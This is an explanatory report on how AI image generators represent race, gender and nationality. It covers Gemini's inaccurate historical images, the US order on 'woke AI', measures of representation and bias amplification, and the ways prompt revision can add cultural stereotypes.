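| A white veterinarian with a dog | The wording fixes race | Gender, age |
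| America's founding fathers | History fixes race and gender | Pose, setting |
| A US senator from the 1800s | History fixes gender and almost fixes race | Age, and occasionally race |

The senators show why a developer can't simply turn off variety for all historical images. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, served in the Senate in the 1870s, so images of senators from that time can accurately include an occasional Black man, but not a woman.

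Robertson argues that the invented senators erase a real history of discrimination. Adding people to a picture can hide the fact that they were excluded, so a child who learned about the 1800s from those four pictures might wonder why women had to campaign for the vote. Katzman and colleagues' football example similarly shows that treating groups identically can deny that race affected people's lives.

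For many historical prompts, nobody knows the right demographic mix. *Synthetic History* (2025), a test of generated scenes from the past, concludes that real data cannot supply a reliable baseline for broad periods and general activities across every culture. It instead uses a language model's estimates, which it calls a coarse approximation. An auditor using these estimates can object to extreme results, such as medieval European farmers who are mostly East Asian, but shouldn't give much weight to a difference of a few percentage points.

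Asking for diversity without regard to history makes the pictures less accurate. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 756 groups of participants in historical events and used GPT-4o to identify, from Wikipedia, which races or genders each group included. They then generated pictures of these people with DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, with and without an instruction to show them as coming from diverse groups. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had paused it.

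One of their scores is the share of seven racial categories on which a picture matches the historical record, with a match meaning that the category is present in both or absent from both. A picture that matches on five of the seven scores 5/7, or 71%. Tossing a coin for each category would score 50% on average. The last column below converts another of their scores into a number of groups.

| DALL·E 3 | Agreement with the record on race | Extra racial groups per picture |
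|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asked for diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with historical facts added | 68.6% | 1.0 |

For the last row, a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added the facts to the prompt. This more than made up for the loss. Each picture still had about one racial group too many, but some of the excess may come from the classifier, which can add a group by misreading a single face in a crowd.

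The results for gender are less reliable. For one of the instructions, all four of DALL·E 3's scores match Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. This may also affect the paper's headline figure, an average fall in accuracy of 11%.

In March 2025, OpenAI ran a test that can detect Gemini's kind of mistake, using prompts that left no room for variation. The people in GPT-4o's images had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3, so mistakes fell from about one in 12 to one in 33.

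This score means little by itself, because a generator that could draw only white men would get the founding fathers right every time. But GPT-4o also drew a wider range of people than DALL·E 3 when the prompt left the group open. Variety on open prompts and accuracy on prompts that fix the group can therefore improve together, which suggests that Google did not have to choose between them.

The test doesn't apply when the user states the attributes, because OpenAI then wants the model to follow the prompt even if the result is historically inaccurate. Someone designing a poster for a musical with a mixed cast may well want a Black founding father, but Gemini's users hadn't asked for one.

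### The US order on "woke AI"

President Donald Trump cited images like Gemini's as a reason for federal policy in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which he signed that July. The order describes an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races.

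The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully and puts historical accuracy first. Ideological neutrality means that developers don't deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

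The order begins by discussing AI-generated images, but it defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses, which excludes tools that generate only images. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's instructions to agencies, extends the documentation requirements to image tools only "where practicable". Chatbots that generate both text and images are covered, but neither document settles whether the rules apply to their images.

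The order is also unclear about open prompts. Its definition of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Taken literally, that covers OpenAI's images of firefighters as well as Google's images of soldiers. A developer could argue that a technique it discloses to users complies with the neutrality principle. The truth-seeking principle hardly helps, because someone who types "a doctor" isn't asking a factual question.

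The order was still in effect in autumn 2026. Vought had given agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and his instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract wording (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, chose softer wording for its contract clause, mostly dropping the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their language models respond factually, and the government can still test the models for bias and suspend their use. The clause took effect on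 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the clause as covering language models and products in which they are a material feature, so it probably doesn't apply to a stand-alone image generator.

### Should a generator mirror the world?

The strongest objection to treating narrow output as bias is that if accuracy is the right standard for pictures of the founding fathers, it should also be the standard for pictures of welders. Suppose 10% of welders are women. On the mirror view, 10% of the pictures should show women, because their scarcity in the pictures would match their scarcity in the job. A developer who raised the share to half would be misinforming people about the present, much as Gemini misinformed them about the past.

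To test the objection, it helps to have a measure that takes the comparison population into account. The representation ratio is

representation ratio = share in the images / share in the comparison population

A ratio of 1 means a group appears as often in the images as in that population. At 0.5 it appears half as often, and at 0 it never appears. The table compares four target distributions for 100 pictures of a welder. For equal shares, the ratio is measured against the target instead of the population. The local figure assumes a user in a city where 25% of welders are women.

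| Target distribution | Women expected | Ratio if 0 are women | Ratio if 10 are women | Ratio if 50 are women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Census shares | 51 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Shares within the occupation | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| The user's own locality | 25 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

The choice of target determines whether ten women are too few or exactly right, and whether fifty are exactly right or five times too many. A generator that draws no women has a ratio of 0 on every row, so it fails even the mirror standard. Chance is an unlikely explanation after enough pictures, because a generator that met the mirror standard would draw 50 men in a row only about once in 200 attempts.

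If 90% of welders are men, always guessing "man" is the most accurate way to guess the gender of one randomly chosen welder. It is right 90% of the time, whereas guessing "woman" at random one time in ten is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This could justify showing a man in each image, but a hundred such images would include no women and so wouldn't reflect the actual mix of welders. A generator built to produce the single most typical picture will therefore produce a narrow range of images when it works as intended.

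The generators that auditors have tested also fall short of the mirror standard. In Gupta and Brown's audit, women's share of the hair stylists drawn by Stable Diffusion XL was about 0.34 times their share of hair stylists in the American workforce. For scientists, the ratio was between 0.02 and 0.38, depending on the version.

The objection is stronger against equal shares. Pictures in which half of all welders are women could suggest that nothing keeps women out of welding, which is Robertson's complaint about the senators applied to the present. Equal shares can be even less realistic for race. If pictures were divided equally among seven racial categories, a group that makes up 1% of the population would appear at about 14 times its actual share. Dave Willner, who had led OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Platformer that generators need to depict both history and the present accurately,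 and noted that not all chief executives are white men. By his standard, developers would have to correct the usual output of image generators as well as Gemini's.

But "the world" could mean the user's city, their country or the whole planet, and reliable figures on welders may not exist for the whole planet. If the developer uses figures for the United States because it publishes good statistics, users in Lagos get images that reflect American welders. OpenAI's long-term aim of fitting images to the user's location would help with that, but it would mostly show people what they already see around them.

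If employers have kept women out of a trade, accurate pictures of it can make that injustice look normal, as Engelmann and Susser argued about image searches for doctors and nurses. A textbook chapter on the current workforce should reflect who works in it now. But a picture in a brochure isn't a claim about what share of welders are women, so a college recruiting apprentices may want to show who could do the job.

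Exceeding the mirror share also has a practical benefit. Platformer notes that it is often unclear what a chatbot's user wants, so offering several kinds of people makes it more likely that one of them suits. If a chatbot offers four pictures of welders at a time, matching the mirror share would put a woman in only 34% of the sets. Including one woman in every set would show women at 2.5 times their share of the occupation, but users who want a man would still have three pictures to choose from.

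The mirror objection does defeat the view that every job should be shown with equal shares of men and women. But it can't justify sets with no women, because a set that mirrored the occupation would include the women who work in it. For most jobs, any share of women between their actual share of the occupation and half seems defensible, depending on what the pictures are for.

### Does Stable Diffusion amplify its training data?

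Developers might say that their generators at least mirror the photographs they learned from, but researchers dispute whether this is true of Stable Diffusion. Friedrich and colleagues reported in 2023 that it exaggerates the skews in its training data, LAION. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that most of the apparent exaggeration comes from an unfair comparison.

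They took 62 occupations, generated 500 pictures for each with each of four prompts, and compared the percentage of women with that in training photographs whose captions named the job. For each job and prompt, amplification is

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training photographs. A positive result means that the generator moved further from an even split. For engineers, *G* is 10 and *T* is 25, so *A* is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all jobs and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

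But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual. In the training data, captions stated the gender for 68% of the photographs of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. The test prompts never stated it. When Seshadri and colleagues looked only at engineers whose captions didn't state a gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. Among engineers whose captions did state a gender, 40% were women. An equal mix of the two kinds of caption gives the overall 25%.

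They then made the comparison fairer step by step:

| Training photographs compared with the pictures | Average amplification, version 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the job | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 points |

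The last figure is a lower bound because some captions state the gender to draw, as in "female mechanic". Using only captions that don't state a gender raises it to 2.05 points, and even those can contain clues such as clothing. So some amplification seems to remain, though much less than in the first comparison. With both restrictions, the amplification was statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts.

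Women's representation ratio is 0.4 (10 divided by 25) when compared with all training photographs of engineers, but 1 when compared with only those whose captions leave gender out. Seshadri and colleagues are right that the second comparison better tests whether the model distorts what it learned. But users who type "an engineer" get 10% women either way, and they are worse off than if the generator had drawn from all the engineers in its data.

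This result also weakens the mirror defence. A generator can copy its data faithfully while the data misrepresent the world, and it can copy the uncaptioned cases while misrepresenting the data as a whole. Sensitivity to small changes in wording weakens the defence further. Seshadri and colleagues found that "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Both prompts refer to the same profession, so at least one set of images must misrepresent its gender balance.

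As a fix, Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to resemble what users type. If more photographs of women engineers had the caption "an engineer", the model would learn to associate that word with women too.

### Letting users choose the target

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, April 2026) proposes letting users choose the target mix of groups, since no single target suits every purpose. Users can choose equal shares, American or global statistics, or their own distribution. A language model looks up figures for the occupation, with sources and a confidence score, and splits the request into versions such as "a doctor who is Asian". The generator then makes images of each version in the chosen proportions. The method works without changing the generator, but naming a group in a prompt can bring in stereotypes about it.

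For doctors, one lookup returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Multiplying these shares by the number of pictures and rounding gives 11, 4, 1 and 4 in a set of 20, but 2, 1, 0 and 1 in a set of four. Because the calculation never changes, every set of four would leave out Black doctors. The same rule would show no women among four welders, even if the target were women's true share of the occupation. The system could avoid this by choosing each picture's group at random or by carrying the remainder over to the next set.

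To check the result, Nizam and Davis add up the squared gaps between the observed shares *p* and the target shares *q*:

alignment error = (*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + …

A lower score is better. For welders with a target of 10% women, a set with no women scores (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02. A set with 20% women also scores 0.02. The formula therefore scores leaving women out and doubling their share as equally bad, although their representation ratios are 0 and 2. Anyone using it to look for erasure should also report the ratio for each group.

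Nizam and Davis tested the system on 36 prompts with four generators, and report that skin tones shifted toward the chosen target. They measured closeness to the target only when the target was a mix of skin tones. When it came from racial statistics, they could check only the direction of the change, not its accuracy, because race and skin tone don't match one to one. They claim that the user's choice of target will be open to inspection, not that it will be a good one. This is still an improvement on Gemini, whose users had no target to inspect.

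Most people won't choose a target, so the developer has to set a default. Nizam and Davis's system uses global statistics where they exist and equal shares of six skin types where they don't. This works reasonably well for "a smiling person". But the language model may find no usable statistics for a crew of Vikings, and equal shares would then produce the kind of historically false pictures that Gemini was criticized for. Before applying any target, the system needs to check whether the historical record already determines who should appear.

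## Prompt revision: adding a group back as a stereotype

OpenAI built prompt revision into DALL·E 3 in 2023, a few months before Gemini's rewritten prompts produced racially diverse German soldiers. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, a language model rewrites the request and passes the new text to the image generator. Rewriting can add missing groups to the pictures without retraining the generator, but an added word such as "Japanese" can change much more in the picture than a person's face.

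### From "a family" to a picnic

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues give examples of prompts before and after revision. One shows what happened when they asked DALL·E 3 for "a family":

1. They submitted the two words, which leave open how many people there are and what they look like.
2. A language model expanded the words into a paragraph about five people having a picnic in a sunny park. It specified an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler.
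3. DALL·E 3 drew a picture from the paragraph.

According to the DALL·E 3 system card, ChatGPT rewrites prompts partly to add details that make the pictures more compelling, and it also removes the names of public figures. After seeing that early users' images showed a narrow mix of people, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions so that the rewritten prompts would describe more diverse people when the user hadn't specified them.

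OpenAI scored how closely its prompt rewriting matched the behaviour it wanted. These scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step raised the score to 77.1, the best result in the tests, but OpenAI released the 64.0 version, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

The system card also warns that rewriting a prompt can change what the user meant and introduce new biases. In one early example, the rewrite added a Filipino man and a white woman to a scene about potato kings. In another, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park, to vary who appeared, also changed the blurred background, because the generator had learned to associate the word with places as well as faces.

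The family picnic has a different problem. If every family looked like this one, families whose members share an ancestry would never be shown, even though each picture would be very diverse. Imagen 4's rewriter changed "a couple" to a man and a woman embracing on a beach, which ruled out a same-sex couple before the image model generated an image. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

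Developers have more control over prompt revision than most users, since someone using a chatbot usually can't read the revised prompt or turn revision off. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that the main model automatically revises prompts "for improved performance" and that developers can read the result. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says revision is on by default for Imagen 4, but developers can turn it off.

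### Snow in Finland, pyramids in Egypt

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 English prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work and religion. They submitted each one without a place, as in "a living room", and then in 31 versions that named a place and used a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. That made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They ran them on DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. (The study's appendix on refusals calls the Google model Imagen 3.)

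They first measured how much naming a place changed the revised prompt. Their marking score uses the same kind of similarity as Ghosh and Caliskan's comparison of pictures, applied to text:

marking = 1 − similarity(revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with a place)

A score of 0 means naming the place made no difference. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places scored nearly as high.

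This suggests that the default setting is closest to America. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a Finnish living room may well look different from an American one. Translation may also explain part of the gap, because the prompts without a place were in English, as were the American and British ones, but the Finnish prompts were not.

The second measure, flattening, tests whether the rewriter keeps adding the same few words whatever the subject. It combines two shares:

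flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. Spread is the share of prompts to which the rewriter added at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Finnish prompts scored highest. Only 15% to 22% of their added vocabulary was distinctive, but the rewriter added at least one of the top ten words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", to between 77% and 96% of the prompts.

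That doesn't mean nearly every Swiss prompt mentioned a chalet. If each of the ten words appeared independently in a fifth of the prompts, 89% of the prompts would still contain at least one.

The ranking also depends on the questionable choice to use an ordinary average of prevalence and spread. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but an ordinary average lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A place with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9 scores 0.55, which ranks above a place with 0.5 on both. The geometric mean (the square root of the two shares multiplied together) would reverse the order, giving 0.42 and 0.50. They say they chose the ordinary average to penalise lopsided scores, but only the geometric mean does this.

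Finally, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they were stereotypes. The words included pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico, and deserts and palms for Saudi Arabia. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", DALL·E 3's rewriter described a runner by the Nile with pyramids in the background. For an Australian opposition politician, it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

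Most of these words are inoffensive clichés, and the two most flattened countries are rich and European. By the criterion of social hierarchy, the cliché of the Swiss chalet matters little. Confining Egypt to its ancient past is more serious because it leaves out the lives of modern Egyptians.

One of the worst-looking words, "loincloth" in GPT Image's list for Cameroon, may be a translation mistake. The model's prompt rewriter often wrote in the language of the prompt, and the researchers then translated the text into English. The French word *pagne* can mean a loincloth or the printed cloth that many Cameroonians wear. The same list includes "wax", a kind of printed cloth, which fits the second meaning.

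### Separating the rewriter from the image model

When a koala appears in both the revised prompt and the picture, the image model might have drawn one even without the revision. To test whether the revision was responsible, Urman and colleagues took original and revised prompts from GPT Image and gave both to two image models with no revision step, FLUX.2 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. They kept all other settings the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures had to come from the wording.

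They limited the main test to English prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, because the language of a prompt can itself change the picture. Another AI model described each picture, and they counted words in the descriptions. These are some of the results for FLUX.2:

| Place in the prompt | Word in the description | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
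| United Kingdom | "jack", as in Union Jack | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| United Kingdom | "decker", as in double-decker | 5.5% | 16.1% |
| Australia | "desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | "kurta" (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |

This is strong evidence that revision can add stereotypes. In each image model, 13 words became significantly more common, although some are weak evidence because "union" and "jack" describe one flag and "sunset" isn't much of a national stereotype. Flattening also rose, most for the United Kingdom. Some of those image scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers seem to have added the shares without halving the result. This wouldn't change the percentage increases.

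The image models also produced stereotypes from the original prompts, drawing Indian people with bindis and dhotis. In the three commercial systems, on average, only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. Most of the distinctive content may therefore have come from the image models, though the overlap might have been larger with a longer word list.

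Revising the prompts also removed some signs of poverty. In Stable Diffusion XL's images for India, "unpaved" appeared in 6.7% of descriptions with the original prompts and in none with the revised ones, while marigolds and rickshaws became distinctive. Viewers might prefer the new images, but the revision had partly replaced one narrow portrayal of India with another.

The causal test used only one rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model the researchers chose partly to save money. ChatGPT may use a better one. In a smaller test on Switzerland, with prompts in German, French and Italian as well as English, revision had an effect beyond that of language, adding lederhosen and fondue. The researchers checked only 150 of the AI-written descriptions by eye. Cameroon was the only sub-Saharan African country included, so the rankings are weak evidence about that region.

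Outsiders may find such tests harder to repeat. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's generator, but around March 2026 the company stopped returning the revised prompts.

### A white volunteer among Black children

In December 2025, the Guardian reported that Google's Nano Banana Pro (the public name of Gemini 3 Pro Image) almost always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children when given the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa".

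Counting the people in the pictures would not reveal an omission, since Black people would be the majority in most of them. It is unsurprising that children in Africa are Black, and the user's words already put the children in the position of needing help. The generator added the white helper, and so left out African volunteers. An auditor would have to count people by role to see this. The finished pictures don't show whether a prompt rewriter or the image model made the volunteer white.

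In 2023, researchers Arsenii Alenichev and Koen Peeters Grietens found a similar link between group and role when they asked Midjourney for images of Black African doctors treating poor or sick white children. Michigan Public reported that year that the generator could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately but had trouble combining them. Essence, citing NPR, reported that the children were almost always Black and that the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 pictures.

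White doctors appeared in about 6% of the pictures, even though the prompts asked for Black doctors. The more persistent problem was that Midjourney made the patients Black. Users couldn't fix this by naming both groups, because the generator tended not to produce a particular assignment of groups to roles.

Later versions may have improved. *Can community-led AI transform humanitarian communication?* (2025), published by Bond, a British network of aid organisations, reports "measurable improvement" from running the same prompts on Midjourney in October 2024. But Alenichev told a panel that when a complex prompt finally produced the reversed scene, further rounds drifted back to a white doctor and Black children (Sadki, *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, 2026). Sadki doesn't say which version Alenichev used, so the accounts may not conflict.

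People also disagree about when a portrayal is stereotyped. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants looked at a generated picture of children using technology in a Congolese village. A South African woman thought it reflected everyday life in rural Africa. A British woman objected that the African children looked regimented, unlike the children in another picture, who seemed to be in a museum.

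### Four combinations of variety and portrayal

In the *Going PLACES* workshops, organisers showed participants an example of each kind of failure. For "a model walking on a ramp", every picture showed white women, which left other people out but didn't demean the women shown. For "Indian man eating with hands on a street", the generator included the man the user asked for but portrayed him badly, as a malnourished-looking, partly unclothed person sitting in the middle of the road.

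Harvard College describes another case of the first kind. For a senior thesis, a student asked GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana for a realistic image of "a human", and mostly got young white men. Together with examples from earlier audits, these cases suggest one entry for each combination:

| | No bad portrayal evident | Stereotyped or negative portrayal |
|---|---|---|
| **Several groups appear** | Gemini 2.5 Flash: four ethnic groups in nearly equal numbers for "the most beautiful person in the world" | Nano Banana Pro: a white volunteer among Black children |
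| **Mostly one group appears** | GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana: "a human" is usually a young white man | An unnamed generator: people with dark skin for "a person stealing" |

The top-left entry has the weakest support because it rests on a small sample and a prompt written to produce flattering images, and nobody checked whether the beautiful people in those images varied in age or build. OpenAI's tests found more variety in GPT-4o's images than in DALL·E 3's, but they didn't measure how the people were portrayed.

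Nano Banana Pro would move to the bottom row if an auditor counted only the volunteers, so the auditor has to decide whose variety to measure before using the table.

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the top-right combination. The researchers prompted three commercial generators for ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, describing each person as coming from a high-income family in one prompt and a low-income family in another. High-income prompts produced lighter skin. Because the same occupations appeared at both income levels, the choice of jobs can't explain the difference. An auditor who pooled all the portraits could find a good range of skin tones without noticing that the lighter ones came from the high-income prompts.

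### Why fixing one failure can worsen the other

OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 removed sexual images, but it also removed many ordinary pictures of women. Prompt revision can instead make a group appear more often but as a stereotype, because it adds the group's name to the prompt, and the images then reflect the model's associations with that name.

Suppose a generator draws 100 teachers and only two are Indian, one of them in a stereotyped setting. The developer adds a rewriter that raises the number of Indian teachers to 20. Because the prompts now contain the word "Indian", 12 of the 20 have stereotyped settings:

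| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Indian teachers | 2 | 20 |
| In stereotyped settings | 1 | 12 |
| In other settings | 1 | 8 |

An auditor looking for erasure would see a tenfold improvement, while one looking for stereotypes would find 12 times as many as before, and both would be right. If the developer then discarded the 12 stereotyped pictures, eight Indian teachers would remain, still four times as many as at the start. Repairing both problems can therefore be better than doing nothing, even though each repair partly undoes the other.

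Naming one attribute in a prompt can also make the others less varied. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested eight image generators, four of which use a language model to interpret the prompt. The prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Across prompts, adding an attribute such as gender increased the skew in the attributes left unspecified. A prompt rewriter that adds women to pictures of engineers could therefore reduce the range of races shown.

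The repair changes the hidden instructions that guide the language model. For each prompt, the language model looks for likely stereotypes and writes new instructions that keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. For plain job prompts in SANA 1.5, one of the generators, the average similarity between pictures fell from 0.871 to 0.744. The generator's score on a separate test of following instructions fell only from 0.785 to 0.784.

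But stereotypes can make a set of images seem more varied when it is measured by a similarity score. Images of one person in a sari, one in a sombrero and one in a kimono would look more varied than images of the same three people in office clothes. Park and colleagues also measured how far the people were from an even mix of groups, but that wouldn't detect the stereotypes either.

A more careful rewriter could vary who appears without changing the setting. For "volunteer helps children in Africa", it might specify a Kenyan volunteer in one picture and a Danish one in another, and leave the clothes and buildings alone. The developer would still need to check the pictures, since Midjourney often ignored explicit instructions about who should help whom.
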